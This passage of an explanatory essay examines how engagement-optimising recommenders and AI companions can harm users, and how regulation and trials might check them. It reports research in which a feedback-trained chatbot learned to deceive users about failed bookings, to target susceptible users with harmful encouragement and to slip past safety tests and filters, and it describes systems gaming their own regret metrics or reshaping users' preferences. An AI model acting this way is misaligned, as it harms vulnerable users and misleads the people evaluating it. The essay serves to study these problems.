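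At minute 31, then, the app could open the search box and keep the recommendations off. The woman could still find a video on fixing a dripping tap, though if she wanted whatever came next, she would have to think of something to search for. But she could get round this restriction too, and the trial doesn't show whether people would keep to it for months.

It is probably fairest to let her choose how strict the limit is when she sets it, with a short wait as the default. She should be able to loosen or remove the limit at any time, with the change taking effect the next day, as in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. If she has chosen a full lock, the designer has good reason to enforce it at minute 31.

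### What the law protects

Some laws and court cases protect people's ability to leave a service, while others restrict the features that keep them using it. A company can comply with one kind and still fail people on the other, for example by turning off autoplay for teenagers but hiding the button that deletes an account.

China has the most direct rule on leaving, in its interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation of the measures, Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to exit. When a user asks to exit through the screen, by voice or by typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. An AI companion that answered such a request with "one more thing" would seem to break this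 rule, but it is less clear whether "I should get some sleep" counts as a request to exit.

The measures also ban emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests, and forbid providers to make dependence a goal of the service. They prohibit virtual partners and relatives for minors. After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind people how long they have been on it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the measures for people who show signs of dependence, but Article 18, as worded, applies it to everyone. Users can also copy and delete their chat history, which would let a roleplayer take his stories with him.

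The measures cover only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, so they don't apply to a video feed or a work assistant. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures probably don't apply to providers outside China either. Where no other law sets a penalty, the fine for a serious violation is at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a provider to shut the service down, which is a much bigger threat to a large company.

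Before the measures took effect, two large chatbot services, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, were removing companions that users had created (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how companion relationships end, found that users find closure more easily when they choose a clear ending themselves. When people blame the platform for a change and think it might be reversed, they can spend a long time trying to get the companion back. A rule that protects users' ability to leave can therefore lead companies to end some relationships in the way people find hardest. The measures do require providers to give notice, where they can, before closing a service.

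The US case that most clearly concerns leaving a service is about Amazon Prime, a shopping subscription. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it signed people up without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC alleged that cancelling online took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and that Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, and to provide an easy way to cancel. The settlement binds only Amazon and protects people who want to stop paying for a subscription, so it doesn't apply to an AI companion that pleads with a user to keep talking at bedtime.

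In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms. A young woman had sued them over harm that she said began when she used the platforms as a child. The verdict compensates her and gives other companies a reason to change features that might lead to similar claims, but it doesn't give users a right to leave easily.

Meta's settlement with American states in August 2026 is also mainly about features. *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) reports that the payment settles claims that Meta's platforms are addictive and dangerous to children. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) counts fewer states, and *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (Holt, 2026) gives a higher sum. Meta agreed to change Facebook and Instagram, and Holt reports that it called on YouTube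 and TikTok to join it in setting time limits for teenagers. A time limit ends a session whether or not the teenager wants to stop, but it doesn't help one who has decided to delete his account and is shown a prompt to reconsider.

The European Union may eventually address both addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In its 2026 work programme, the European Commission scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of the year, and it asked about both problems in its public consultation. A proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, so the act does not yet protect anyone who is trying to leave.

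Rules about leaving have the practical advantage that outsiders can easily check them. A regulator can test whether an AI companion lets people leave by saying goodbye to it 200 times and reading the replies, whereas judging whether a feed is addictive requires the company's data and a theory of what its users want.

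## Keeping the system from corrupting its own evidence

Suppose the company behind the woman's video app stops rewarding its system for watch time and starts rewarding it for low regret and few departures. These are better targets. But the system also chooses what she sees before she answers a survey or decides to leave, so it can influence the evidence that the company uses to judge it. It could improve its score in at least four ways without helping her:

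- Soothe her before the survey. A funny clip, or a message that everyone needs to unwind, might lift her mood just long enough for her to answer.
- Ask only the contented. If the survey mostly appears after daytime sessions, it will miss what she feels at one in the morning.
- Change what she approves of. If she comes to care less about sleep, she will regret losing it less.
- Forestall her attempt to stop. If the system predicts that she is about to delete the app, it can show her a video from a close friend first.

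Nobody has to plan any of this, because a system that tries many small variations and keeps whichever improve the score may keep these too.

### When unhappy people leave

Measured regret can also fall without any trick, because the app's users change. Suppose 1,000 people use an app and 300 of them regret the time they spend on it, so measured regret is 30%. Over the next month, 200 of those 300 leave and everyone else stays. Now 100 of the remaining 800 feel regret, or 12.5%, although the app hasn't changed and nobody's experience of it has improved. If 200 new people then join who haven't had time to regret it, the figure falls to 10%.

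A company that also counts departures will notice that something is wrong. But if it penalises the system for departures, it rewards the system for keeping unhappy people. The system can then improve both numbers by serving people better or by making them feel content with what they already get, which may be easier.

Changes in who gives feedback can distort a trend in either direction. Among rated conversations with the chatbot Claude, those with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The conversations may have got worse, or different people may have started rating them.

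### Predicting when people will tire

To forestall an attempt to stop, a system has to see it coming. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, built a model that could help with this, although their aim was to reduce addiction. They fitted the following formula to about a million records from 10,000 volunteers on a short-video app:

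appeal of a video = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C measures how long someone watches the video, and T is a discounted total of what they watched earlier in the session. The researchers estimate a, b and w from the data. If w is positive, earlier watching makes the next video more appealing, much as past smoking makes the next cigarette more appealing in Becker and Murphy's theory. On average, appeal rose for the first 6.7 minutes of a session, then fell as people tired.

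The researchers trained a language model to imitate these viewers and used it to test two ranking methods that mix in less popular kinds of video. The simulated peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. They conclude that variety can reduce addictive behaviour.

That conclusion needs testing on real viewers. The researchers calculated appeal from predicted clicks and the share of each video that people watched, so an earlier peak means engagement fades sooner. The study has no data on regret. The researchers also say that similar videos both keep people watching and tire them out. If so, more variety might end a real session early or prolong one that was about to end.

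Xu and colleagues point out that a company could use the same mechanisms to grow. They suggest that, for adults, the simulator could help schedule videos so that people keep coming back without burning out. If the model forecasts that a woman will tire in two minutes, the app could suggest going to bed, or it could switch from cookery to football before she tires. A regulator who inspected only the forecasting model couldn't tell which the company intended.

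### When the system can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than reminding them to eat vegetables. It therefore soothes Alice, who goes back to junk food and is sincerely satisfied. A survey would then find no regret, even though this outcome would have horrified Alice when she made her original request.

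The usual model in machine learning has no room for this problem. In that model, a system in state s takes an action a, reaches a new state s′ and collects a reward R(s, a, s′), and the rule for working out the reward never changes. Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how she judges events, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. An action can now change her mind as well as the world:

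T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the next state is s′ and her next frame of mind is θ′. Each frame of mind has its own reward function, so she can give the same event different scores at different times. The designer has to decide which score counts.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first and scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, showing him three in a row earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, more than leaving him alone would.

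Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find an example in which each one goes wrong.

| Whose judgement scores what happens | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It turns Bob into a believer if the system plans more than two steps ahead |
| The person at the end | It turns Bob into a believer even if the system plans only one step ahead |
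| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one, even if he has begun to change his mind |
| The person as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her to become wiser than that, and may still influence her badly |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the way she changes as it would have been | Often the system can do nothing |
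| The person at each moment, with no planning ahead | Clickbait scores well now and costs her trust later |
| One version of her that the designer thinks is right | The designer has to choose it, and pursuing its goals can still change her |
| Every version of her, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | Often the system can do nothing |

A system that serves only a person's original wishes can still have a reason to change them. In a second example, adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one, he will hate it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet, which changes what he wants, and then keep him writing while he is miserable.

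The second row of the table matters most for anyone who collects reports of regret. A survey at the end of the month scores the whole month by what the person thinks at the end. Waiting gives her time to learn how things turned out, which is the advantage of hindsight feedback, but it also gives the system a month to influence her views. Carroll and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF has the same problem, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

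Planning over a shorter period helps only partly. A system that plans one step ahead won't learn to change someone's values gradually, but it can still learn to use clickbait. Planning over a longer period can reveal clickbait's later harms, which Carroll and colleagues say is one reason YouTube explored it. But they also prove that, in a simple model where a person can change her mind permanently, the best plan over a long enough period will always change it if she would then give higher average scores than the system could otherwise get.

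These toy examples use invented scores, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often. The researchers are cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of how to do it. Kanwal and Tran's 2026 proposal, which combines later endorsement with limits on influence, is one attempt to work without a perfect rule.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the commercial form of this problem "preference laundering". A system gradually shifts what people want towards whatever makes money, then serves those wishes as if they had been the users' own. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't measure how often it happens.

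### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether training on users' ratings can produce this kind of behaviour. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on both.

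Some of the simulated users wanted approval for something harmful. A 49-year-old manager with high blood pressure, who had tried several times to quit smoking, asked whether it was too late to quit. A pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more. After training, the chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to replace the stock exactly so that nobody would notice. In a different test, where a booking tool always failed, the chatbot learned to tell people that their booking had gone through.

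In those first tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made most users in the therapy-like conversations sensible and left a minority who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2%, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and behaved well with nearly everyone else.

The chatbot could see notes about each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent. Because these notes might make the test too easy, the researchers also tried other clues, with half the users susceptible. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target them even faster. When both kinds of user opened with the same words, so that the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with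 the others.

This makes the harm hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the harm either. After training with 2% susceptible users, the chatbot scored about the same on them as the original model.

The safeguards worked poorly:

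- The researchers mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily have thought the problem solved.
- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking test, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but it began to talk people out of wanting to book, for example by mentioning bad weather.
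- They read the chatbot's reasoning. It nearly always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user, so someone looking for an admission of bad intent would rarely have found one.

According to the researchers' summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the filter eventually rejected almost every therapy conversation, but the chatbot still learned from the few that passed. Among those, slightly more indulgent answers got slightly better ratings, and the chatbot seems to have extrapolated from this to even more indulgent answers. Removing the worst examples is therefore not enough if more indulgent answers still get better ratings among those that remain.

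No real people took part, and the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harm. The experiments show what training can do with such users but not how many exist, though a few probably do. Anca Dragan, who worked on both this study and the one about Alice and Bob, explains why in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). Someone with an addiction he would rather not have may dislike being told not to give in, so his ratings reward the answer that feeds it. She adds that a system that stays unsure about what people want is less likely to be misled by coincidences in their feedback, but will still learn the wrong thing if the feedback is consistently biased.

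Developers already train on signals like these. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes developers who rewarded an assistant for answers likely to get a "Love" reaction, partly because people who give such reactions tend to keep using it. Over ten past updates, the predicted rate of these reactions closely tracked the actual rate (correlation 0.95). The developers could therefore predict the reaction, but this doesn't show that it meant people were better off. The developers warn that the signal mainly captures a positive tone and recommend combining it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Adding checks is sensible, but the booking test shows how a system can learn to satisfy a check and still mislead people.

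### Users who change their behaviour to steer the system

People can distort the evidence too, often for good reasons. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. They told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. In a five-minute session, the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs and the second group 6.4. Both groups heard songs drawn at random from the same collection, so their taste in music can't explain the difference.

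Some may just have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But a third group, who heard nothing about how the algorithm learned, used the buttons more than the group told about listening time, although neither group's instructions mentioned the buttons. People who expected personal recommendations at the end seem to have been teaching the system, since they skipped more songs and gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who didn't expect any.

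About 47% of participants described doing something similar on services they normally use. That figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its totals varied a lot between attempts. Some people avoided liking a song they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar songs. One person liked a song they hated because they wanted more punk.

The same will probably happen to reports of regret once people know how the company uses them. If the woman learns that saying "I regret this" shortens tomorrow's session, she may say it when she wants help and deny it when she wants to carry on. Someone who is bored with his feed might claim regret just to change it. These answers are still useful as requests, but they no longer measure how people feel. A company that wants to know whether its system works therefore needs a separate survey whose answers don't affect anyone's feed.

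### How to test whether a system works

A test should make each of these distortions hard to introduce or easy to detect. No study has tried the whole procedure below, although researchers have used most of its parts separately.

1. Assign people at random to the new system or the old one, and count everyone in the group they started in, including those who leave.
2. Before the trial, ask people what would count as an improvement for them, such as being asleep by midnight on weekdays. This gives the earlier person a say and provides something to check besides her later mood.
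3. Have an outside organisation run the surveys, a month after the sessions in question and again after six months. The company shouldn't choose whom to ask or when, and the system shouldn't know who is about to get a survey. People should know that their answers won't change their feed.
4. Survey the people who left as well as those who stayed.
5. With their agreement, cut some people in both groups off for two weeks, then let them choose freely whether to return.
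6. Publish in advance which result would count as failure, and publish the outcome whatever it is.

An example with invented numbers shows why the first and fourth steps matter. Suppose a company promises that a new ranking will reduce regret by at least 5 percentage points, and tests it on 2,000 people for three months.

| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
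| Still using the app | 900 | 700 |
| Regret among those still using it | 270 (30%) | 105 (15%) |
| Regret among those who left | 60 of 100 | 255 of 300 |
| Regret among everyone assigned | 330 (33%) | 360 (36%) |

The company's dashboard shows that regret has halved, but among everyone assigned in the trial, it has risen by 3 points. Although a rise that small could be chance, the trial makes a true fall of 5 points very unlikely, so the ranking has failed.

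The average result isn't enough to judge a system by, because the system could help most people and harm a few. If 2% of people are susceptible, a group of 1,000 would include only 20 of them, too few to study. The organisers should recruit extra people who have tried to stop using the app, report their results separately, and count serious harm to them as failure even if the average improves.

The break shows whether people come back without being prompted. They should choose before they regain access, with no notifications, and it should be equally easy to return, return with a limit or stay away. Someone who kept watching only because the next video started automatically may not miss the app. But people also go back to smoking after they quit, so choosing to return counts in the app's favour only if the person is still glad of it a month later. Choosing to stay away isn't conclusive either,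 because a group of friends can move their conversation somewhere else in two weeks.

The organisers should also examine how a chatbot gets its results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how much it changed people's beliefs and their decisions when something real was at stake. A developer needs both measurements because otherwise a chatbot that lowers regret by flattery could get the same score as one that lowers it by giving better advice.

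Random assignment can't settle what to do when the new system has changed what people value. If people say they are happier, but sleep less and see their friends less than they had hoped, their earlier and later judgements conflict. The organisers could describe these changes to people in the comparison group and ask whether they would want the same for themselves. The decision would then at least not rest entirely on people the system has influenced.

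### Who could require the test

A company that earns money from every minute of use has little reason to pay for a test that might show it should reduce use. The limit-setting tool in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment cut use by 16%. If a better feed did the same, a company funded by advertising could expect to lose roughly that share of its income, unless advertisers paid more for the remaining minutes. A subscription service has less to lose, since members pay the same whether they watch for one hour or three.

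A regulator with the legal power could require every large service to run the test, so that no company would lose customers to a rival by being the only one to cut back. A court or a state could also make the test a condition of a settlement. Whoever requires the test should choose the outside organisation and have the company pay for it through a levy, because an auditor who depends on the company for its next contract also has a stake in the result. If trials weren't registered in advance, a company could run five and publish only the best one.

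Outside researchers can do part of this without permission, as Allcott and colleagues and Mozilla did. But only the company can randomly assign people to different versions of its ranking, so someone has to be able to make it do so.

### The privacy cost

A record of who regrets what also identifies people who struggle to stop. A gambling company would pay well for it, and an employer or a divorce lawyer might want it too. The system itself could also misuse the record. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained needed only a few clues about people to select which ones to encourage.

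To evaluate a system, though, the company needs only totals. The outside organisation can keep the individual answers, give the company group averages and delete the rest when the trial ends. An old survey method called randomised response can also protect people. Each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 30% of people feel regret, about 65% will say "yes", made up of the 50% who tossed heads and 30% of the other half. The organisation can work backwards from 65% to 30%, but it can't tell whether any particular "yes" is true. But the coin adds noise, so an equally precise estimate needs more than four times as many people.

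This method can't help a particular person, because the service can't offer her a limit if it has no record that she wants one. She could keep a record of her regrets on her phone, where an app can use it to remind her of her plans without sending it to the company. She should be able to read and delete it, even on nights when she would rather not be reminded.
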